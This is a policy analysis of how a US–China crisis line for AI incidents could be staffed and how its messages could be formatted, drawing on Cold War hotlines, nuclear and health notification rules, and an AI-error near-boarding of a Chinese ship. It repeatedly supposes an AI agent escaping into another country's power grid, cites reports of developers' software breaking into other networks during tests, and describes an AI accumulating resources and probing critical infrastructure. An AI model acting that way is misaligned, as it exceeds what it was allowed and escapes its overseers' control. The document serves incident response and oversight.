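Most of these harms shrink if the expert advises the duty officer and does not speak to the other side. She can still leak information, but she cannot reveal a secret by asking the other side a careless question, and nobody has to wait for her before acknowledging a call. The argument therefore supports having an expert available at short notice, but not on every shift.

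### An escaped agent and a stolen model

In the escaped agent case, the company in state A holds most of the facts about the agent, including its instructions, permissions and logs. The electricity operator in state B knows which machines the agent has touched. Neither government has much of this information at the start. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their software had broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. Officials outside those companies would have had to ask the developers what had happened, whatever the officials' profession.

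A diplomat can therefore take state B's first message, as long as a scientist who knows which engineer to call joins her soon after. A military officer could take it too, but that would send the wrong signal. Intelligence staff have less to offer in state A than in state B, where they may have helped trace the traffic. If they did, state B's duty officer could expose a secret method by explaining how her government knows the agent came from state A.

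Ruhl describes a harder variant, in which China learns that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China might call Washington, but neither government would have the facts. Chinese and American experts could compare guesses, but a diplomat who could get a quick response from the third government would be more useful.

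The order of importance among these staff changes if thieves copy the weights of state A's most capable model. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. The company's security team may know what was taken and roughly when, but it may find out late because copying a file leaves the original in place. Intelligence staff are the most likely to know who has the copy. AI scientists can estimate what the model could do if misused and what signs of its use a defender might look for.

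Karson and Koh would use their channel for theft by third parties, and would send elsewhere any clearly adversarial incident that officials have attributed to a state. On the first night, though, state A may not know who stole the file, and its duty officer could be calling the state responsible. Even if state B is innocent, it learns from the warning that a valuable file has been stolen, and its own agencies might look for a copy.

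She therefore needs advice from an intelligence officer before she calls. That officer should not be on the line, because his presence would raise the suspicion that state A wants to avoid. A diplomat with a short, cleared text is probably the best person to speak. Spending half an hour on the wording does less harm here than it would with an agent loose in a power grid, because the theft has already happened. It still does some harm if the thieves are about to use the model.

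### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The episode became public on 18 September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

According to Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's findings, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary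 work.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board. Then officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and no official version has replaced it. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which is responsible for forces in the region, had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three US senators demanded investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). One of CNN's sources thought the episode "almost started a war".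 Biddle goes further and argues that it could have led to human extinction. An armed boarding would have been dangerous, but several more things would have had to go wrong before it led to a nuclear exchange.

The crew and the shipping company presumably knew what was on board, and Chinese officials could probably have found out. The analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The officers who launched the aircraft seem to have known neither fact. They thought they were dealing with nuclear smuggling, so they had no reason to use a line for AI incidents, and an AI scientist on that line might never have been called.

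A military officer might have asked his Chinese counterpart about the cargo, but the DTL's 48-hour notice rule would have made the call useless that day. Few commanders would warn a suspected smuggler before boarding, and they would have had little reason to believe a reassuring answer. Diplomats would have faced the same difficulty.

Officials inside the US government caught the error by checking the source material. Schuler does not identify them or explain what prompted the check. They may not have needed much knowledge of AI, since comparing a report with its sources is ordinary intelligence work. Knowledge of AI could have led to an earlier check, because someone who knows how confidently a chatbot can invent things would have wanted to see the sources before anyone launched an aircraft. But that person would have needed to know that a chatbot was involved, and CNN found no single standard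 across the US military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information. For this kind of incident, a label disclosing the chatbot's use would have helped more than a better-staffed line to Beijing.

The line would have mattered if the boarding had gone ahead. Beijing would have wanted to know within minutes whether the United States had started seizing Chinese ships. An American officer would have been the most believable person to say that the boarding was a mistake and that the troops were leaving. But the officer would have needed to know what the analyst knew, and the US military might have taken hours to discover its error. Washington might also have hesitated to admit it. Bessent's description of the new channel covers serious incidents involving either side's models, and a false report that sends armed troops towards a Chinese ship ought to qualify, but it is hard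 to imagine any government volunteering a warning about it.

### The 2013 links between Washington and Moscow

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin gave technical teams, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) and senior officials separate links for handling cyber incidents, rather than choosing one group. In their joint statement, they said the NRRC link was meant to reduce the risk of "misperception, escalation and conflict" (published papers of the Obama administration, 2013).

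The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three links. The lowest joined the two countries' computer emergency response teams, the government technicians who deal with attacks on networks. They were to continually exchange technical information about malware and other threats that seemed to come from each other's territory. The second link, between the two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), was for formal inquiries about incidents of national concern. The centers' existing watch officers would pass questions to the other side's relevant authorities. The highest link was a secure voice line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, for managing a crisis directly. The two governments planned to build it into their existing hotline.

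The middle link was for questions, which Bessent did not mention when he described the US–China channel. Under the 2013 arrangement, state B would have had an agreed way to ask state A whether it knew anything about the agent that state B had found.

Nearly all public accounts of how the links worked in practice concern one exchange. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration sent Moscow a message about Russian hacking. Officials told NBC, whose report The Independent summarised, that the administration had never used the cyber line before. Newspapers called the line the "Red Phone", but the message seems to have gone by email through the NRRC, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted in a fact-check that the sender used a template designed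 for crisis communication. It rated false a claim by Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, that the line was an ordinary one on which heads of state make phone calls.

The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The first American message referred to a public statement of 7 October, in which US intelligence and homeland security officials had blamed Russia, and to the scanning of state election systems. The US then sent more technical information about the hacking. Russia denied any connection and replied that it had been a victim of some of the same activity. The other five were presumably acknowledgements and the like.

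The exchange mixed the layers. The NRRC carried both technical data that would have suited the emergency response teams and a political warning that would have fit more naturally on the voice line at the top. According to a US official quoted by NBC Philadelphia, Washington told Moscow in part of the message that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to that law.

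Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the Senate committee that Washington used the NRRC because Russian officials had often objected that it was not using standard channels for its complaints. She did not see the message as an escalation. James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO commander, called using the line "a dramatic step". Both may have been right, since the line's first use in more than three years was bound to look dramatic, even if the sender considered it routine.

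The message's effect is also unclear. An administration official called the Russian reply "noncommittal", according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". Obama had already confronted Putin in person in September, and the US had publicly accused Russia on 7 October, so the hotline message explains at most part of any decline.

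In 2021 the two governments set up talks on cybercrime at something closer to the top level. High-ranking teams from several agencies met, and Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of the Security Council, led the Russian side, according to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*. He had the same title as the Russian official on the 2013 voice line. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Khramov later told a Russian newspaper the White House had stopped taking part in March 2022, the month after the invasion of Ukraine. In April 2022, also according to TASS, he said Washington had closed the cybersecurity channel altogether. These are only Russian accounts, and they don't establish what happened to the three links from 2013. Still, the high-level group stopped work while the NRRC watch continued, which fits the idea that lower-level contact survives political trouble better.

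### Whether separate links would help with AI

Giving engineers a separate link is the best answer to the objection about slow replies, because the duty officer can then acknowledge a message and say when the next one will come without waiting for the engineers. Even in the untidy exchange of 2016, the warning came first and further technical data came later.

A technician who sees only malware samples can't leak a political warning, but senior officials see all the important information. The person who talked to NBC was a senior official.

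A technical link may worsen suspicion, because it asks two rivals to exchange engineering details routinely, and American and Chinese officials would each wonder what the other's engineers were learning. In 2013 both sides could describe malware without revealing much about their own best technology, but a useful warning about an escaped agent or a stolen model has to describe what that technology can do. Washington and Beijing would probably need to agree on a short list of facts that their experts may exchange, such as the network addresses an agent has used and the time the company switched it off, and require a senior official's approval for anything else.

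The 2013 design also assumed that governments held the technical facts or could get them from their own emergency response teams. With AI, the developer often holds those facts, and none of the three links reached a company. An AI version would also need a connection within each country, working at night as well as by day, between the government's experts and the developers' engineers.

More links also make it easier for a government to contradict itself. If state A's engineers tell their counterparts that the agent is off while its duty officer is still writing that nobody knows whether it is, state B may conclude that one of them is lying. Someone has to see the messages on every link, and the duty officer is best placed to do so because she is awake and in touch with both the engineers and the ministries.

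That is a reason to build the middle link first if Washington and Beijing can agree on only one. A duty officer from a diplomatic or general operations watch can bring in an AI scientist, a military officer or a minister by telephone, and can take advice from intelligence staff without putting them in contact with the other side. Two teams of engineers who exchange data can't bring in all these people. If the troops had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing would still have needed someone to call, but the engineers would have had no data to exchange.

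## Which agencies could staff each end of a US–China line

The agency that hosts the line determines which scientists the duty officer can wake, which minister will take her call and whether a company has to answer her questions. The United States and China each have several agencies that could host the line, but all of them lack something it needs.

### What a host has to supply

A host agency needs a round-the-clock watch, legal authority, technical expertise and access to leaders. In the invented case, staff on watch would read state B's message at 02:00. The agency would need legal authority to speak to a foreign government on state A's behalf. It would also need some legal power over the company, which might otherwise withhold the agent's logs until its lawyers are available. Technical expertise would help the agency tell a nuisance from an emergency. It would need access to leaders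 because a senior official may have to approve an admission that the agent came from state A.

A host agency can get some of what it needs from other agencies. A scientist from another agency can advise by telephone, and an operations centre elsewhere can take the first call. Permission to speak to foreigners is harder to get at night, because the agency that holds it will want to read whatever goes out in its name. The best host is therefore probably an agency that already has this permission and can get the rest quickly.

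Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds no institution in either country that combines model testing, national security authority, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to top political decisions. It calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that power and the knowledge of how to test AI models mostly belong to different officials. Asia Society's requirements are for a dialogue that might one day produce enforceable agreements. A crisis line needs less, since a government can warn the other about an escaped AI agent without settling industrial policy, but the gap would still slow down an overnight call.

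### The State Department, with CAISI behind it

The most detailed public proposal for host agencies is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They would have the State Department lead the American end, with support from CAISI. The department speaks for the United States abroad and already runs the NRRC. Elmgren and Koh also expect its new Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with AI models that have advanced cyber capabilities. CAISI would supply the technical knowledge. It is the government's main point of contact with the companies that build the most advanced models, and the White House's AI Action Plan makes it responsible for standards on responding to AI incidents.

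Elmgren and Koh also describe how an "AI Risk Reduction Center" could join the two agencies, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The NRRC has a similar arrangement, with a diplomat in charge and a military officer as deputy. The director would be authorized to speak, and the deputy would know whom to call at the companies. The center would still need a round-the-clock watch, because neither of them would be at the desk at 02:00. The cheapest option would be to have the officers already on shift at the NRRC staff the AI line and to keep CAISI's scientists on call.

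More than one office within the State Department could claim the line. Asia Society considers the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability the natural choice for the arms control side of an AI dialogue, because it already handles escalation risks and strategic stability. It adds that an arms control approach may not work if the talks turn to the release of commercial models. A secretary of state could quickly settle a dispute between two bureaus, but one between departments would take longer, and several other agencies want a role in governing advanced AI.

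The US cyber and nuclear agencies would each be valuable on some calls, but they are too specialised to host the line. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, has made what Asia Society calls "a major power play" to lead on AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian networks, so the duty officer would want it on the call if an AI agent got into a power grid. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more bureaucratic influence than either, but Chinese officials would take every question from it as espionage. The National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. The duty officer would want the nuclear laboratories on the call if a model had helped somebody with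 a bomb design.

### CAISI's money, powers and nights

CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although the website of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still uses both names. Its budget is small for what the government expects of it. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the year, including $10 million for the center, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that even a limited version of the center, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year.

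In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte also offered an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million, but FedScoop reported that he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need.

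The staff is small too. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), called the center "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April the White House had pushed out a new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had been a researcher at Anthropic. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, then turned to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

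CAISI could probably afford a six-person watch. If each officer cost $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, the watch would cost $1.2 million, or 8 per cent of $15 million. But on IFP's figures, CAISI already has too little money for its ordinary work. It could therefore offer an on-call expert at night, but it would be a poor choice to run the desk.

CAISI also cannot force a company to share information. Its arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI are all voluntary, and it cannot license a model or stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 asks the developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but this too is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) disagrees, calling the result a "secret, de facto licensing system". Even if that is right, the power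 to approve releases would not obviously give CAISI the right to see an agent's logs during an emergency. A company whose agent was loose in a foreign power grid would most likely cooperate anyway, but it might want to talk to its lawyers first, and CAISI could only ask it to hurry.

CAISI may now have better access to leaders, though the change worries its supporters. The Trump administration recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which described concerns about the center's independence. A shorter path to the White House would be useful for a crisis line, but an informal arrangement would be hard to rely on at 02:00 because it may be unclear whom to call and whether that person can decide anything.

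Chinese officials may also be wary of questions from CAISI. NIST (2026) lists tracking US–China competition on AI and protecting American AI from adversaries among the center's focus areas. NIST also gives it the job of helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. CAISI evaluates Chinese models too, including GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. A Chinese official who received a technical question from CAISI could reasonably wonder whether the answer would be used in the next assessment. Keeping a diplomat between them would not remove that worry, since CAISI's scientists would still read the answer, but the diplomat could at least make sure that every question was about the incident.

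### China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs staff the Chinese end together with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and now its lead AI regulator. The ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise. They also consider letting the CAC lead, to reach experts faster.

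The CAC meets more of the four requirements than any single American agency does. It has power over companies because providers of generative AI services have to register with it and developers of large models have to pass security assessments. It also works with technical bodies such as CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team. In September 2025, under the CAC's guidance, CNCERT/CC and a national standards committee issued version 2.0 of an AI safety framework that covers cyber misuse and loss of control. An emergency response team is also more likely than a regulator's office to have staff on duty at night.

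The CAC is also close to the leadership. The party commission above it includes Cai Qi, who is Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body. Asia Society expects AI warnings from the CAC to reach the top quickly. Elmgren and Koh instead value the CAC's ability to pass a notification to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. Ideally, the host would do both. It is hard to predict which the CAC would do first in a real incident, but it may well notify the leadership first, because officials prefer to have their superiors' backing.

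The drawback is that the CAC also polices what Chinese people may read online. Its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The CAC is both a state agency and a party organ, an arrangement known in China as "one institution with two names". Elmgren and Koh recommend dealing with it as a state agency. That would make the paperwork easier to defend in Washington, although the same officials would presumably read the messages.

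China's foreign ministry can speak for the country and, given its size, presumably has people on duty at night. But it lacks the rank and the budget to direct the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the industry ministry or the armed forces, so a duty officer there could ask the CAC to call an AI company but could not order it to. The ministry also depends on outside specialists, such as those at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

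Asia Society describes the AI roles of several other bodies roughly as follows. The last column is an estimate of how useful each would be during a call.

| Chinese body | Its part in AI | Possible use during a call |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, technical standards | Reaching AI companies and its own emergency teams |
| Ministry of Public Security | Network security, cybercrime | Finding a criminal who is misusing a model |
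| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence, state security | Advising on foreign involvement, out of the other side's sight |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding, some international AI meetings | Finding researchers |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, data centres | Very little at night |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls, trade talks | Reaching American trade officials |
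| People's Liberation Army | Military AI | Explaining an incident that involves its own systems |

The table leaves out a national AI institute because China has no such government agency. The nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders unveiled in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. It is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. It doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do, and it has no authority over companies or mandate to negotiate. It therefore has no staff for overnight shifts, but it could help assemble a list of on-call experts. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published its own framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, would be an obvious first choice. The Beijing Academy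 of Artificial Intelligence would be a more awkward one because it is on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, so somebody in Beijing will have to coordinate the response to a domestic AI emergency. That person will know more in the first hour than the foreign ministry, and the ministry's duty officer will need their phone number.

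### Who has done the talking so far

If past meetings are a guide, the hosts could be entirely different agencies. At Geneva in May 2024, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the CAC, the industry and science ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission took part in supporting roles. So the mismatch that Brookings described was mostly in who was in charge, because diplomats who specialise in the United States, rather than technical officials, ran the Chinese side. Brookings reports that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

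Asia Society is less impressed with the American delegation than Brookings is. It regards both delegations as generalists because neither came from an institution that could test advanced models. Both descriptions can be fair, since Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy but neither belonged to a testing body. Asia Society also argues that this is the main reason the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration in 2025. That seems too strong, because the new administration was lukewarm about the subject and might have dropped a channel full of scientists just as readily.

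Economic officials took over the talks in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York, and Bessent led the American side with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry then said it would stay in touch with Washington on follow-up work through the economic and trade consultations. If the crisis line used the same channel, the Treasury would answer for the United States and the commerce ministry, or He's office, for China.

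The Treasury's main strength is Bessent himself. He has the president's ear and a long-standing interest in AI, and he speaks for the administration on matters well outside finance. After the Shenzhen meeting, for example, he described the leaders' understanding on military AI in remarks that AsiaOne carried. But the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player on AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to be stretched just coordinating with other agencies. His access is also personal, so a Treasury watch officer could rely on it only while Bessent was secretary and answered the officer's call.

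Basing the line in a trade agency would also tie it to the disputes most likely to interrupt it. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. The officials arguing over those restrictions would also have to pass on any warning about an escaped AI agent. Elmgren and Koh mention a related American worry, that China might demand concessions in return for taking part. A commerce ministry has more to ask for than an internet regulator. It would probably be sensible for Bessent and He to finish negotiating the line and then hand it to other agencies.

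### Military incidents and the proposed dialogue

Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts mainly because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first. That leaves open what to do about the armed forces' own AI. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS report by Sarah Godek and Elmgren, addresses this by proposing a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, which the two governments would introduce in phases. The subgroups would include military and civilian cybersecurity specialists, technical officials, and people from industry.

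The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries hold regular talks about safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them.

They would leave military AI in the physical world to existing defence channels, including the maritime talks and the DTL. If a Chinese naval drone rams an American ship, officers should deal with it, partly because they control the equipment. A diplomat in Beijing may also be unable to find out what happened, since the Chinese military has its own channel, which the foreign ministry has no power to direct. An American question sent over a civilian line could therefore reach someone unable to answer it. Godek and Elmgren recognise that the defence channels would have to adapt, and the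 DTL's two-day notice rule is an obvious place to begin.

Dividing incidents this way works better for drones and ships than for software. The agent in state B's power grid has no physical form, and at 02:00 nobody knows whether a military is behind it. A dialogue that included both civilian and military cybersecurity officials could at least agree beforehand to send such cases to the civilian line until someone shows that a military is responsible. That rule would have few drawbacks, and state B's officials would not have to identify the culprit before choosing which line to call.

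The dialogue's subgroups would meet on a schedule, so they could not answer calls. The dialogue complements the earlier IAPS proposal, which describes who would be on duty, by providing a committee to write the rules and study the mistakes. Elmgren and Koh say that notification might sit within or alongside a standing dialogue. Including industry would be particularly helpful because the companies hold most of the facts and their engineers would otherwise first hear of the procedure during an emergency.

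### When a diplomat reaches a regulator

Suppose the company in the invented case is American, the power grid is Chinese, and the two governments have chosen their host agencies separately. The State Department staffs one end of the line and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) staffs the other. At 02:20 the American watch officer sends a short cleared text saying that an AI agent has escaped, that the company is trying to stop it, and that she will write again at 03:00.

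The CAC's officer reads the message as a regulator would. He wants to know which model is involved, whether other Chinese networks use it, and why the company's safeguards failed. These are reasonable questions, but the diplomat can't answer any of them until a CAISI scientist calls back. The officer could also order Chinese firms to block the company's services, or open an investigation with the American message as its first piece of evidence. The company's lawyers will foresee this and press Washington to say as little as possible next time.

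A call in the other direction would fail differently. If a Chinese diplomat reached a scientist at CAISI, the scientist might understand the danger at once but have no authority to tell him anything. The most useful thing she could do would be to wake someone at the State Department, who would have to start from the beginning.

A party body at the Chinese end would make it somewhat harder to judge how reliable an answer is. In China the party outranks the ministries, so a reply that came through the CAC's party commission might be more reliable than one from the foreign ministry. But the American officer might not know who had approved it, or whether she was talking to people who wanted to stop the agent or to people deciding what the Chinese public would hear about it. A difference in rank could also cause problems, because a Chinese officer whose superiors report to the Standing Committee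 might have a decision within the hour, while she was still trying to reach an assistant secretary.

Soldiers staff the NRRC in Moscow and diplomats staff it in Washington, which suggests that a line can work with different kinds of agency at each end. But most NRRC messages are routine forms, so it matters little whether a soldier or a diplomat reads them. A warning about an AI agent, and the questions that follow, would depend far more on the judgement of the people who write and read them. A mismatch between agencies would therefore matter most in the first few years, before the two sides had established routines.

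The simplest remedy is for both governments to have their foreign ministries speak and their technical agencies advise, as Elmgren and Koh propose. If Beijing insists on the CAC as lead, the State Department should have a CAISI scientist join at the start of any call, because the first reply from the other side will probably be technical. Either way, each government should tell the other beforehand which agencies will read its messages. A promise not to use a notification as grounds for regulatory action, even if it lasted only a few days, would make companies more forthcoming. But a regulator would find that promise hard to give, since the incident might be of the kind the regulator exists to prevent.

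### A British end

Britain could copy the American half of the IAPS proposal almost directly. Its AI Security Institute has the technical expertise, and the Foreign Office, which can speak to other governments, could take the call. Like CAISI, the institute would do better to keep scientists on call than to run its own watch. A smaller country with an institute could have an existing situation centre take the first call, as Austria does for nuclear accidents.

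The British could not just use Washington's list of contacts, however. The Chinese co-chair of the China–UK dialogue on AI was Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department and coordinates its work on AI, according to Elmgren and Koh. The Americans dealt instead with the ministry's North America department in 2024 and with trade negotiators in 2026. If an escaped agent reached networks in both Britain and the United States, two parts of the Chinese government could receive warnings on the same night, and someone in Beijing would have to notice that they described the same event.

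## Pre-agreed message formats

If London and Washington both warn Beijing about the same escaped agent, Chinese officials can match the two messages quickly only if both contain the same facts. If the British gave only the agent's network address and the Americans gave only the company's name, nobody in Beijing could tell whether there was one agent or two. An agreed message format, a template that fixes which facts a notification contains and their order, would prevent this.

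A format also helps separate what the sender knows from what she suspects. "The agent is in the office network and is trying to reach the control systems" reads like two facts, but the second may be an engineer's guess, and a separate label for guesses would make that clear. A format also saves both sides effort, because a duty officer at 02:00 can fill in boxes instead of composing a diplomatic note, and her counterpart, who may be just as tired and reading in a second language, knows where to find the line about the power grid.

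Formats are easy to confuse with thresholds, which are rules for when to send a message, and severity scales, which rate how bad an event is. Even with a perfect template, state A's duty officer would need a threshold to know whether to report the escaped agent. If she had only the threshold, she would have to word the report herself. The severity rating can wait longest, because at 02:00 the agent has not broken anything.

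### Numbered notifications under New START

The NRRC has the most developed formats. The U.S. Department of Defense publishes those for New START, which are numbered from 2 to 43. Nearly all have the same structure: an identification code, a reference to any earlier message, the content in numbered lines, a space for remarks, and a closing line that repeats the code. The code gives the sending country, the year, the message's place in that year's sequence and the format number. A gap in the sequence would therefore suggest that a message was missing, and a message without its closing line is probably incomplete.

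Format 15, for a missile launch, needs little prose. The sender gives the planned date, the launch area, and the area where the warheads or dummies will come down, either as four pairs of coordinates or as a circle with a centre and a radius. The sender also states whether there will be one launch or several and, if applicable, gives the radio frequencies of the missile's test data. Dates and coordinates hardly need translating. The US State Department notes that computers could translate some formatted notifications automatically, and that its own outgoing messages are always in English, so the receiver has to translate them.

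Three of the formats are for cases where the others fail. A state uses Format 41 to ask what an unclear notification means, Format 42 to clarify or correct a notification, and Format 43 to send anything that fits nowhere else. An AI line would need all three from its first day, and states would probably use Format 43 most for the first few years.

The New START rules require the sender to fill in every field not marked "If Applicable". That is reasonable when a government is describing its own missiles, but in the first hour of an AI incident, the honest entry for many fields would be "not known yet". The rules for an AI form should explicitly allow that answer. Otherwise officers will guess, or delay the message until they can complete it.

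Missile notifications are also easier to check than AI notifications. Notifications under the earlier START treaty were meant to help each side understand activities that its own satellites and other remote monitoring had detected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. State B could similarly check part of an AI notification against what it sees the agent doing inside its own network, but it could not check who controls the agent, because the company in state A holds that evidence.

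If Washington and Beijing write their format for AI crisis messages into a trade deal, it may lapse with the deal, so a short separate agreement would be safer. Russia kept sending launch notices after it suspended New START, and those notices come under a separate 1988 agreement, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023).

Al-Sayed adds that drafting short formatted messages could force states to start thinking about technical and organisational questions. Officials who want a box marked "who controls it" first have to reach a difficult agreement on what control means.

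### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Civil nuclear emergencies are closer to the AI case, because the sender seldom has all the facts. Under the 1986 Early Notification Convention, a state whose accident may send dangerous radiation across a border must first report what happened, when and exactly where. As they become available, it then sends details such as the cause, "assumed or established", the weather, radiation measurements, protective measures and how the release is likely to develop. A government can therefore send a useful first message without explaining the accident. The IAEA has standardised forms for these exchanges, and states can also report voluntarily when notification is not obligatory. An AI line should also allow voluntary reports, so that a government could send a warning without first conceding that the event was "serious".

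The nuclear severity scale is separate from the forms. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and governments use it mainly to explain events to the public. Japan's regulator first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4. It raised the rating to 5 a week after the earthquake and to 7 only after a month, long after neighbouring countries needed to know about the wind and the radiation.

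The International Health Regulations, under which states report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), contain a good example of a threshold. For a disease that is not on a fixed list, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

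A state must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. At 02:10, State A cannot yet answer the first question about the escaped agent, but the event is certainly unusual and has already crossed a border. State A would therefore send a notification before knowing whether the lights would go out. For an AI line, a better fourth question would be whether the other government might mistake the event for an attack.

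The deadlines would have to be shorter. The Regulations give a state 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it, which is quick for an outbreak but much too slow for an AI agent in a power grid. The Regulations also list a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, for which a state must report even a single case without first answering the questions. A duty officer could apply a list like that in seconds.

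### AI incident schemes

Karson and Koh suggest three starting points for a US–China template: the OECD's common reporting framework, the AI Incident Database and the AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Researchers and policymakers use all three to learn from events after they happen.

The OECD framework has 29 criteria, including the type and severity of harm, the industry and the people affected. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. One entry, OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), is about the US–China talks themselves. Its AI-generated summary misspells Bessent's name, and according to the accompanying explanation, no harm or incident had occurred. Such entries may help an analyst count trends, but an officer handling a crisis can't wait for news reports.

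The AI Incident Database also draws on published reports. It records who allegedly built and deployed a system and who was allegedly harmed, so it already has a way to mark claims as unproven. The CSET framework gives analysts a definition of harm that requires an identifiable AI system, an entity that suffered or might suffer harm, and a direct link between the two, which may take months to prove. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes five databases, including the OECD's and the AI Incident Database, as useful but limited in coverage and consistency.

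Judged as templates for the first half hour, all three lack much the same fields:

| What state B needs to know at 02:30 | Why a database can do without it |
|---|---|
| Is the agent still running? | The event is usually over |
| What could it reach next? | The harm has already happened, or has not |
| Who can switch it off? | Somebody has done so, or it no longer matters |
| What should we do now? | Nobody is waiting for instructions |
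| When will we hear more? | The next revision can come at any time |

The wider literature has the same emphasis. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* (2025) sets out seven dimensions of reporting systems, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards, but speed is not a separate dimension.

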